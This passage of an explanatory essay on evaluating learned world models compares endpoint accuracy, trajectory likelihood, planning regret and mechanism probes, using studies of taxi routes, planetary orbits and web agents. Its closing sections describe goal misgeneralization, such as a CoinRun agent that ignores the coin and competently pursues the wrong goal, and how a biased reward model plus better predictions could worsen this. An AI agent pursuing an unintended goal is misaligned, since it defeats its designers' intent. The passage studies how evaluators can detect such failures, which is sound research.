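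The result is striking, but it rests on one training seed per version and 50 episodes per cell. The best version for far goals also saw one frame of history while the others saw three, so accuracy may not explain the difference. The score was squared error, not likelihood, and was computed in each version's own learned code. Each plan covered only 25 steps, so the planner judged plans by their distance to a goal that most of them couldn't reach. The fault could therefore be in the planner's endpoint cost and not in the models. One-step error was a poor guide to success on far goals here, but Singh didn't test whether 100-step endpoint error would have been better.

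Planning success also has a weakness as a test, because the success rate depends on the planner and the goals as well as the model. In the same reproduction, Singh replaced the near goals with each episode's original target and allowed three times as many steps. Success still fell from 84% to 8% on the same 50 episodes, with the same released weights and planner.

### Judging a prediction by its use

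Some researchers keep step-by-step prediction but change how they score it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models that predict text, arranges training rewards by how far they are from the likelihood of the predicted words and how close they are to the consequences of the prediction.

*RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) stays fairly close to likelihood. It first trains a model by maximum likelihood, then uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's complete predictions on the measure that users care about. For text games, the measure was whether the whole predicted state was correct, and accuracy rose from 33% to 57%, or to 63% with a reward tailored to the task. For web pages, the measure combined the share of predicted changes that were right with the share of real changes that the model found. This score rose from 50% to 65%, but the success rate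 of a web agent that planned with the model rose only from 12.1% to 14.3%.

Reinforcement learning also reduced repetition, which likelihood training had encouraged. About a fifth of the tokens in each video frame were the same as in the frame before, so copying was often a good guess for the next token. When predicting seven frames of robot video, the likelihood-trained model fell into repetition 48.6% of the time. A few hundred steps of reinforcement learning cut the rate to 9.9%.

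That video reward added up the errors over all seven frames, so its success is evidence against using likelihood, not against scoring whole paths. The original likelihood-trained model still beat the retrained one when the evaluator drew 100 predictions and kept the best, which suggests that it covered more of the possible futures. Wu and colleagues also found that models generally did best on the measure they were trained on, so training on a poorly chosen measure will produce a model that is good at the wrong thing.

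*Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft and several universities, goes further toward judging predictions by their consequences. Suppose an agent is shopping online for a product that appears on the real results page. A predicted page that omits only that product matches nearly every word, but the agent can't use it to buy the product. If the predicted page instead omits several other products, it matches less well, but the agent can still buy the one it was looking for.

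Their measure, the Behavior Consistency Reward, asks how a predicted page would affect a fixed reference agent. Let $\bar\ell_{\text{real}}$ be the average log-probability per token that this agent gives to the recorded next action after the real page, and $\bar\ell_{\text{pred}}$ the same after the predicted page. The reward is

$$R = -\,\lvert \bar\ell_{\text{pred}} - \bar\ell_{\text{real}} \rvert.$$

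If the recorded click has an average log-probability of −0.1 after the real page and −2.3 after the predicted one, the reward is −2.2. The reward uses the absolute difference, so it also penalizes a predicted page that makes the correct click more obvious than the real page does, since the task would then be easier in the world model than in the real shop.

The researchers checked the measure by deleting either the target product (the harmful deletion) or irrelevant products (the harmless one). The harmful deletion scored higher on word overlap, 0.96 against 0.80, and a GPT-4o judge that saw only the content also scored it higher. On the new measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the harmful deletion scored 0.10 and the harmless one 0.76.

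Training on this reward improved some outcomes that exact-match accuracy missed. For tasks that an agent could solve in the real shop, the test measured how often the actions it planned in the world model also succeeded when replayed in the real shop. In one setting, the world model's exact-match accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%, but GPT-4o's success rate on replay rose from 0.71 to 0.89. For a weaker agent in another setting, the rate rose from 0.34 to 0.48, but that was an increase from only 10 to 14 of 29 tasks.

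Retraining the world model improved planning only slightly. An agent based on GPT-4o solved 19% of tasks without looking ahead, 26% with the ordinary world model and 26.5% with the retrained one, a gain of one task in 200. Huang and colleagues trained each version only once. Their measure also covers only one recorded action and one reference agent, so a prediction could preserve that action and still distort the alternatives.

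### Final states, predicted rewards and real successes

People often confuse the accuracy of a model's final-state prediction, the reward it predicts for a plan, and the plan's success in the real world. A predicted reward is evidence about the model only when compared with the real reward.

Huang and colleagues had a very small language model play 200 text adventure games. It appeared to win 85 of them inside an ordinary world model, but won none of the real games. With the retrained world model, the number of false wins fell to 19.

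Accurate reward predictions don't guarantee good choices either. Suppose the office robot can take one of three routes, and two models predict its chance of success on each:

| | Route A | Route B | Route C | Average error | Real chance on the chosen route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real chance | 90% | 60% | 30% | – | – |
| Model 1 | 70% | 40% | 10% | 20 points | 90% |
| Model 2 | 74% | 76% | 30% | 11 points | 60% |

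Model 1 underestimates every route's chance of success equally, so it still picks the best route. Model 2 has about half the error but picks the wrong route. Model 1 is therefore better for choosing a route, but neither model is reliable for deciding whether a 75% chance of success is good enough to send the robot at all.

Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark whose leaderboard opened in July 2026, measures both things. For each question, the world model receives a short history and five action sequences, four of them similar and one random. It predicts the total reward of each, and a fixed rule picks the highest. The benchmark already has the real reward of every sequence, so it can compute

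$$\text{normalized regret} = \frac{\text{best real reward} - \text{real reward of the pick}}{\text{best real reward} - \text{real reward of the random sequence}}.$$

In one question, a robot arm has to press a button, and the five sequences to choose from have real rewards of 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33. A model that picks the second-best sequence has a regret of 0.59. Picking at random would give an average regret of 0.58, so a model with a regret well below 1 can still be no better than guessing.

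The benchmark reports the error in predicted reward separately, because a model with badly wrong predictions can still pick the best sequence by luck. The benchmark fixes all its sequences in advance, so the test is open-loop.

### Declaring what the model is for

Yu and colleagues, who distinguished the narrow and broad readings of "world model", argue that much of the confusion comes from mismatched claims. A paper may present a world model as useful for control and then support this with evidence about the look of its videos. They arrange the kinds of evidence on a ladder, shown here with examples for the office robot:

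| Level | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Visual plausibility | The predicted video looks real |
| L1 | Prediction of recorded futures | The predicted trip matches a recorded one |
| L2 | Fit with the instruction | The robot in the video heads for the dock |
| L3 | Physical plausibility | It doesn't pass through walls |
| L4 | Response to actions | A different command changes the trip correctly |
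| L5 | Reward and outcome | The predicted chance of arrival is right |
| L6 | Ranking of policies | The better steering program also does better in the model |
| L7 | Planning and improvement | Plans made with the model work in the building |

This ranking orders the tests by how directly they bear on decisions. The first four levels (L0 to L3) serve as diagnostics, and L4 counts as the first real test of a model meant for decisions. The top three levels give the most direct evidence of usefulness. A model can do badly at L0 and still do well at L7.

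The ladder doesn't determine whether to score the path or the endpoint. On recorded trips, trajectory likelihood and final-state accuracy both belong at L1. Either could count toward L4 if the evaluator returned the robot to the same starting point and tried different commands. An endpoint score reaches L5 when it measures the outcome the user cares about.

Yu and colleagues recommend that developers declare a model's intended use before reporting any score. Developers should name the tasks, the kind of policy, the available actions, the horizon and the decision the model will support. For the office robot, they might specify that the model will be used to choose among ten commands on trips of up to 100 steps. An evaluator would then know that a one-step error, or an excellent score on 20-step trips, is only indirect evidence of how well the model works for that use.

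They also propose measuring how much a planner can exploit a model's mistakes, by subtracting the real value of the chosen policy from its predicted value. Jiang's model of the 20-step sequence would have a gap of 100, because it predicted 100 points and the policy earned none. If a leaderboard needs a single number, they suggest setting it to zero for any model that fails at L4, L5 or L6, so that attractive video can't make up for the failure.

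They concede that a simpler score may be a good substitute where someone has shown that it tracks the result that matters. They also accept that an engineer choosing between complete systems may only need to measure whether each one actually succeeds.

### Which score should lead

Final-state accuracy should be the main metric when the horizon is fixed, the user needs only the last state, and nothing along the way can cause harm. Someone who wants to know the temperature of a cup of coffee after an hour doesn't need the cooling curve. The test has to include the actions the user will take, and if the environment is stochastic, it should use a proper scoring rule, such as log loss on the final state. Jiang's examples showed that an improper outcome loss can give a false model a better score than the true one.

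When comparing existing policies, evaluators should give the most weight to the accuracy of the predicted outcomes, or of the ranking they produce. A company choosing between two steering programs needs to know which will reach the dock more often, and adding the same bias to both predictions won't change the ranking. To decide whether either program is safe enough to use, however, the company needs accurate probabilities.

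When the model's job is to choose actions, real planning success should be the main measure if real trials are practical. The trials should use the planner, goals and horizon of the intended task, since Singh's results changed completely when the goals were farther away. Where real trials are too slow or dangerous, regret on a set of recorded action sequences can substitute, provided the set includes the kinds of plan the planner will produce.

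Trajectory likelihood should be the main test when the path itself matters, as when a robot arm carries a full cup or a vehicle passes pedestrians. It is also better when the developer doesn't yet know which endpoint, horizon or reward the model will serve, because an endpoint score on one task is weak evidence of performance on another. The test requires a model that outputs probabilities, and the state should include what could matter and exclude irrelevant details such as flickering lights.

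## Does accurate trajectory prediction show that a model has the right mechanism?

A model can predict the right path using the wrong mechanism, just as it can predict the right endpoint using the wrong path. Suppose the office robot always turns left at the junction because of its built-in steering. One world model has learned this, while another has learned that the robot heads for the brighter corridor. On every recorded trip, the lights were on in the left corridor and off in the right, so both models gave the left turn a probability of 99%. Their path scores are equal, and more trips under the same lighting won't distinguish them. If someone swaps the lights, the first model still correctly predicts a left turn, but the second predicts a right turn.

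*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) opens with the example of Ptolemy's Earth-centered model. The model accurately predicted where objects would appear in the sky, but it implied that the Moon was at times twice as close to Earth as at others. It would have passed if scored on the Moon's direction alone, but failed if the score included distance.

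### Good directions and an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for hidden errors of this kind in models of Manhattan's streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a sequence containing the origin, the destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". They then trained three transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn. One learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and the third from random walks.

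Between 96% and 99% of the models' routes for new pairs of origin and destination were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

Predicting legal moves is weak evidence of the right mechanism, however. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full. A model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Trajectory likelihood is a stricter test. If the players choose at random among the columns with room, the model's log-likelihood for the whole game is about 160 nats lower than that of the correct probabilities. But the average difference is only 0.02 nats per move, because the model's probabilities are correct until a column fills up.

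Vafa and colleagues therefore designed two tests of whether a model tracks the state (here, the current intersection and the destination). The compression test takes two routes that lead to the same state. Any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. The model accepts a continuation if it gives each turn a probability above 1%.

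The distinction test compares two routes that lead to different states. Some continuations are legal after only one of the routes. Recall is the share of these differences that the model predicts, and precision is the share of predicted differences that are real.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
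| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The legal-turn figures are rounded, and no model was perfect. The first two models failed both tests. The third could tell different states apart, but half the time it treated two routes to the same state differently.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the third model's routes. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map had streets pointing in impossible directions and passing over other streets. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

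In the detour test, each turn the model chose had a fixed chance of being replaced by a random legal turn. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

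The shortest-route training sequences averaged about 41 symbols, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would affect roughly a third of routes of that length. About a third of the shortest-route model's routes failed, which suggests that it rarely recovered from a single detour. The random-walk model, which was trained on many unusual routes, was far more robust.

### A faithful map that the tests missed

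In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the random-walk model's activations and came to a different conclusion about its map. They found a separate direction in the activations for each intersection. For 99.4% of intersections, this direction was enough to recover the exact set of legal turns. When they inserted an intersection's direction and then a legal turn, the direction for the correct next intersection grew more than any other in 77% of cases.

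They also showed that the model uses this information. They edited its activations to represent the taxi at an intersection next to the destination, and checked whether the model's next turn would reach the destination from there. This worked in at least one trial for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to the model losing track of the taxi's location. The directions that represent different intersections overlap, and the signal for the current intersection weakens when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the test that produced the impossible map.

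A model can fail the compression test even when its activations encode the correct location. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the activations encoded the correct shared intersection after both routes, yet 94 pairs failed. Moving the destination farther away lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17, although the encoded intersection was still almost always correct. The failures came from long, unfamiliar continuations rather than confusion about where the routes had ended.

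The original tests therefore correctly showed that the model was unreliable, but they could not show why. The new analysis also concerns the best of the three models, so finding a faithful map there doesn't explain away the near-total failure of the shortest-route models after a detour.

Changes to training can improve the scores. Teoh and colleagues point out that a transformer can look up any earlier symbol, so predicting the next one doesn't force it to summarize the past in a compact state. They add a second objective, predicting the model's own next internal state, and report more compact representations. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), training models to predict several symbols ahead improved compression on the taxi benchmark, and adding another training term improved robustness to detours.

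### Accurate orbits and inconsistent forces

Planetary motion is a harder test, because Kepler could predict orbits well without knowing the law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained on orbits would learn more than how to predict them. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next bin.

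On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an $R^2$, the share of variance explained, above 0.9999. A high $R^2$ is easy to get here, because a forecast that the planets don't move would explain more than 99.8% of the variance one step ahead. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that forecast's after one step and about 1,000 times smaller after 100 steps of free rollout, although the 100-step estimate is noisy.

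The researchers then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a new task, to predict gravitational force. Newton's law gives the force between masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

A model that already used masses and distances to predict orbits should need few examples to learn to calculate gravitational force. For our own solar system, the model tested was given the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

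In a larger test, they fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. It returned five different formulas, including

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F \propto \sin\!\Big(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\Big).$$

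None of the equations the search found resembled Newton's law. In a control test, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of a simple nearest-neighbor predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it used a different law for each sample. But the five samples were drawn at random from one test set, so a simpler explanation is that no short formula fits the predictions well and the search returned whichever formula fitted each sample best. Under either explanation, the fine-tuned model was not using Newton's law.

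### What an inductive bias probe measures

Force is only one quantity that depends on the state. The paper's main method, the inductive bias probe, tests many such quantities at once. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when it extrapolates from little data. If a model organizes its inputs by state, it should extrapolate by state too.

For the office robot, an evaluator could randomly label each position in the building 0 or 1, fine-tune the world model on a few trips labeled by where they end, and have it label other trips. Two trips that end in the same place should get the same label, whichever corridors the robot took. The evaluator would repeat this with many random labelings, because two different places will share a label half the time by chance.

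Write $\hat m_D(x)$ for the label that the model gives to history $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ for the true state. The probe's two scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big],$$
$$\text{D-IB} = 1-\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big].$$

R-IB measures whether the model treats inputs that share a state alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between inputs in different states. These resemble the compression and distinction tests, but they measure how the model learns a new task rather than what it already predicts. The researchers rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

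For orbits, the researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which every label was a number computed as a linear function of the planet's state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the orbit model on each dataset and compared the copies' predictions with those of a learner that was given the true state. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states, and they also often made different predictions when the states were similar.

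They ran the discrete version on the board game Othello and on a world in which an agent moves along a line of five positions. On the line, the transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting the state and 0.68 for distinguishing between states. An LSTM, an older type of network that has to carry forward a summary of the past, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

In Othello, the models tended to group boards with the same legal next moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar directions. Each intersection still had its own direction, however, so grouping by legal moves doesn't prove that a model lacks the information to tell the grouped states apart.

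### Kepler or Newton?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied to the orbit study in February 2026 with *From Kepler to Newton*. They attribute the failure to three choices in the model's design, which they corrected in turn.

The first was the use of bins. A transformer starts with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, so it has to learn the layout of space from data. In the released orbit model, Liu and colleagues found that the best linear readout of position from the bin representations had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. The model's map of space was too coarse for computing accurate distances, which gravity depends on. Using fewer bins gave a better map, but the simplest solution was to feed in the coordinates as continuous numbers.

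Continuous coordinates led to the second problem, unstable rollouts. Small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so the model learned to predict from imperfect inputs. With the best noise level, the continuous model predicted orbits more accurately than the binned one at every training set size they tried.

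The model still didn't learn Newton's mechanism until they corrected the third choice, the long context. When a model sees only the last two positions, $\vec r_t$ and $\vec r_{t-1}$, a standard approximation for a short time step $\Delta t$ is

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\vec a_t,$$

where $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so the model needs the acceleration, and therefore the force, to bend the path. A model that sees a long history has another option. It can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along the curve, as Kepler would have done.

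Liu and colleagues used linear readouts to test which quantities each model represented:

| Positions the model sees | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

The failure to represent forces is therefore not inherent in transformers. But a developer who chose the model with the lower prediction error would have picked the Keplerian one, which represented forces less well. Liu and colleagues suggest that a fit to many past points is less sensitive to noise. For a single planet and a fixed star, Newton's law implies Kepler's ellipses, so perfect versions of the two models would make the same predictions on every undisturbed orbit.

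The new setup was easier than the original because it had one planet, one time interval and a star of constant mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. The original model had to handle different masses. Also, a linear readout shows only that a quantity is present in the activations. Testing whether the model uses that quantity to make predictions would require editing the activations, as Beckmann and colleagues did in the taxi case.

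### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

In a second reply from the same month, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the test is flawed because fine-tuning can overwrite the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared full fine-tuning with a linear readout that left the model unchanged. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the readout's force predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, while the fine-tuned model's had a correlation of 0.05. A linear readout of the raw inputs reached only 0.45, so much of the first readout's accuracy depended on what the model had computed from those inputs.

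They attribute the damage partly to narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star's mass was always the same. Fine-tuning weakened the model's representations of speed and distance but not of mass.

Fine-tuning can also make a bad model look good. In a supernova simulation, where every model had predicted the dynamics poorly, the readout from the unchanged model estimated energy with an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, apparently because the model learned the task from scratch.

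This is a serious objection to using the probe to measure what a model has learned, but a weaker one to using it as Vafa and colleagues intended, to measure how well a model adapts to new tasks. If fine-tuning on a small dataset destroys the useful representations, a user who fine-tunes the model that way will get poor results, even if the model had learned the physics beforehand.

### When the mechanism makes a difference

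If two models give the same probabilities after every possible history and for every possible action, no planner could benefit from switching between them. Someone who only wants predictions could therefore object that the mechanism doesn't matter. Vafa and colleagues prove a related result in the taxi study: a model recovers the full set of legal routes exactly when it separates legal from illegal next turns after every legal history.

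No test set includes every history, so a difference in mechanism matters when it changes predictions in conditions that the user will encounter but the test left out. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, and a collision suddenly increases its speed by 10% without changing its direction. By Newton's law, its new orbit will reach a distance of 1.53. A model that continues the old circle predicts that the planet will stay at 1. A model that computes the force from the last two positions has the information it needs to predict the new orbit once both positions are from after the collision. Liu and colleagues expect mechanisms like Newton's to generalize better to new conditions, but present this as speculation.

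In robotics, the most common untested condition is a different choice of action. Suppose a robot's velocity is $z$, its motor command is $a$, and its next velocity is $z + a$ plus noise. In the recorded data, the controller almost always brakes the robot to a stop, so $a = -z + u$, where $u$ is a small random variation. A false model predicts $2z + 2a$, as if the robot sped up by itself and had brakes twice as strong. On this data, a correct model predicts $u$ and the false one predicts $2u$, which are nearly the same.

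If $u$ has a variance of 0.0001, the false model's average squared error on the recorded data is also 0.0001. If an evaluator instead chooses commands at random, independently of the velocity, and the commands and velocity each have a variance of 1, the error is $z + a$ and its average square is 2. With noise of variance 1, the false model's extra log loss is 0.00005 nats per step on the recorded data and 1 nat per step under random commands. One step under random commands therefore provides as much evidence, on average, as 20,000 recorded steps.

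*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for linear systems with Gaussian noise, including models that have to learn the state from observations. The error for untried actions can exceed the error on the recorded data by a factor inversely proportional to the smallest variation in the actions once the state is known. If that variation is zero, no amount of recorded data will help. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves a similar limit on working out how much of an agent's shortfall comes from its world model. The model may be exact in every situation the agent visits, while all the uncertainty is about actions the agent never tried.

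### Scoring paths under interventions

Evaluators should score paths under interventions and in new conditions, as well as on held-out recordings. An intervention is a change the evaluator makes deliberately, such as choosing a different action from the same starting point, closing a street or pushing a robot.

Trajectory likelihood works as well on these new paths as on old ones. When the lights at the junction are swapped, one of the two robot models gives the left turn a probability of 99% and the other gives it 1%, so their log-likelihoods differ by 4.6 nats after a single trip.

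Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, apply this approach to models that predict in a learned code. Let $r(s)$ be the code for state $s$, $f$ the real dynamics and $\hat f$ the model's. They call a model faithful if different states have different codes and

$$\hat f(r(s),a) = r(f(s,a))$$

for every state and action. In other words, predicting from the current code has to give the same result as waiting for the real next state and encoding it.

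Researchers tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They gave each model random actions and compared its rollouts with its encodings of what actually happened. From camera images, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards even though their rollouts became inaccurate within a few steps. Velocities were harder to recover from the models' encodings than positions. The researchers suggest that the agents' policy and value networks may make up for the poor predictions. Some of the inaccuracy could also be due to the random actions, which may have led to states that the agents rarely visited in training.

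An evaluator can't test every intervention. The most important ones to test are those the model will face in use, including the actions a planner is likely to pick. The next best are those for which plausible mechanisms would produce different outcomes. An automated search can help find them. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, search for legal sequences of chess moves that cause a model to predict an illegal move. Such a search can reveal errors, but it doesn't measure how often they would occur in ordinary play.

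Knowing the mechanism can also help evaluators find failures. According to Beckmann and colleagues' analysis, the taxi model is most likely to lose track of its location when it has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. An evaluator with a limited number of test rides should include many that meet both conditions, because ordinary held-out rides almost never do.

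## Can path scores detect misgeneralization?

A taxi that finishes at the wrong address may have lost track of its location, as the Manhattan model did on long routes, or it may have been heading for that address from the start. An endpoint score records the same failure in both cases. Better predictions would help the lost taxi, but they would make the other one reach the wrong address more reliably.

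Model misgeneralization occurs when a world model that predicts well on familiar data predicts wrongly in new conditions. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that an agent can be said to have a goal only if its behavior in the new conditions is close to the best possible on some non-trivial task.

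The difference matters most for an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts the reward. Better state predictions usually make the agent more competent. But Ngo, Chan and Mindermann point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that if the reward model is systematically biased, better state predictions could worsen goal misgeneralization, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

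### Comparing three paths

Suppose the office robot should take a parcel to the mail room. An evaluator can compare the path that the agent's world model predicts for its chosen plan, the path the robot actually takes, and the path its designers intended. The table lists only the last stop on each path, but the evaluator can compare the entire paths.

| Predicted path | Actual path | Intended path | Likely fault |
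|---|---|---|---|
| Mail room | Kitchen | Mail room | World model |
| Kitchen | Kitchen | Mail room | Goal |
| Kitchen | Mail room | Mail room | Both |

The evaluator should suspect the world model if the predicted and actual paths differ, and the goal if those paths match each other but not the intended path. In the last row, the robot planned to go to the kitchen but reached the mail room by accident, so it would get a perfect endpoint score.

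These are only grounds for suspicion, since the paths can differ for other reasons, such as chance. If the model gives the robot an 80% chance of reaching the mail room, a trip that ends elsewhere has a log loss of 1.6 nats, but a correct model would incur that loss on one trip in five. If the robot makes ten trips and at least eight of the ten trips end elsewhere, chance is a poor explanation, because a correct model would do that badly only about once in 13,000 sets of ten trips.

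The predicted and actual paths can also differ because the robot can't see everything. If someone has closed a door since the robot last passed it, the predicted path goes through the doorway and the actual path stops at the door, even though the model correctly predicts how robots and doors behave. The evaluator can check for this by rerunning the prediction from the true starting state. The designers may also have information that the robot lacks, such as a report of a wet floor, so the intended path should be the best one available to an agent with the robot's observations.

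Planners add a complication because they favor plans that the model overrates, as with the sequence of 20 Rs. If the model wrongly predicts a gap in a wall next to the mail room, the planner will send the robot into the wall. The predicted path passes through the gap and ends at the mail room, which shows that the robot doesn't have a strange goal, though an observer might conclude that it does.

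The opposite mistake is harder to diagnose. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the corridor to the mail room is blocked, so the planner has the robot leave the parcel in the kitchen. The predicted and actual paths agree and both depart from the intended one, which suggests that the goal is wrong. But the error is in a prediction about a path that the robot never took. To find it, the evaluator has to give the model the actions for the intended path, record its prediction, and run those actions in the real building. If the model predicted failure and the robot succeeds, the model was wrong. If the model predicted success and the planner chose the kitchen anyway, either the goal is wrong or the search missed the better plan.

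The comparison also assumes that the designers know what they want. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem about 89% of the time. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted lines, but not if they wanted yellow things, and the training mazes fit either goal.

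### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved it to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

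The coin had some influence on the agent's behavior, since the agent missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it.

This agent's network chose actions directly from images, without a world model, so there was no predicted path to inspect. The network did include a critic, which estimates future reward. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference. But the estimate did not reliably indicate what the agent would do. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, yet the agent kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

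Applying the three-path comparison to CoinRun is therefore a thought experiment that needs a different kind of agent. Ngo and colleagues describe PlaNet, which generates many action sequences, predicts a trajectory for each, and picks one based on its predicted reward. Suppose a similar agent learned the same behavior in CoinRun and its world model predicted the game perfectly. The probability of a recorded game would still be the world model's factor times the policy's factor, and the goal would affect only the policy's factor.

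An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks the end of the level could have the same world model. Their dynamics likelihoods would then be identical and perfect, even on levels where the coin has been moved, so we can't use the score to tell which goal an agent learned.

Adding rewards to the recorded path helps a little. An agent whose reward model predicts 10 points at the end wall would incur a large loss when it arrived there and got nothing. This happens only on the changed levels.

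The imagined path could reveal more. Suppose the agent runs past the moved coin to an empty end wall. These are three possible explanations:

| Predicted path for the chosen plan | Other evidence | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the coin and ends at an empty wall | The model correctly predicts that a detour would collect the coin | Goal |
| Passes the coin and finds another at the wall | The real wall has no coin | World model, which has learned that every level ends with a coin |
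| Passes the coin and ends at an empty wall | The model wrongly predicts that the detour would be fatal | World model |

All three agents take the same actual path, so even a perfect recording of their behavior wouldn't distinguish them.

### Path likelihoods under rival goals

An evaluator can also score the policy factor by calculating how likely the agent's behavior would be under each possible goal. Suppose an agent that seeks the coin would miss it on 5% of the changed levels, and an agent that seeks the end would miss it on 80%, picking it up by accident on the rest. If the agent misses the coin on three changed levels in a row, its behavior is $16^3$, or 4,096, times as likely under the second goal. On the original levels, the agent would take the same path under either goal, so the ratio stays at 1 even after a million games. Familiar test data couldn't separate the rival mechanisms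 for the orbits for the same reason.

Langosco and colleagues build their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on a comparison of this kind. They compute the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ averaged over many possible goals $R$, and again averaged over policies $d$ that aren't directed at any goal:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

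where $\eta$ is the prior probability of each goal or policy. An agent's goal has misgeneralized if it earns little reward in the new conditions and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under the goal-directed mixture. They tested this in a small grid world where any open square could be the goal:

| Behavior | Log loss if goal-directed | Log loss if not | Probability of being goal-directed |
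|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the training layout | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30.0 | 99.99% |
| Gets stuck when the start moves | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Reaches the goal from any start | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The likelihoods distinguish the agent with the wrong goal from the one that gets stuck, but not from the robust agent, because the wrong-goal and robust agents both behave as if they had a goal. To tell those two apart, the evaluator also needs the reward or the most probable goal. Path scoring succeeds here, but it scores paths against hypotheses about goals, not against a world model. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a useful prior over goals is difficult and that the computation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments.

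### Do plans predict what agents do?

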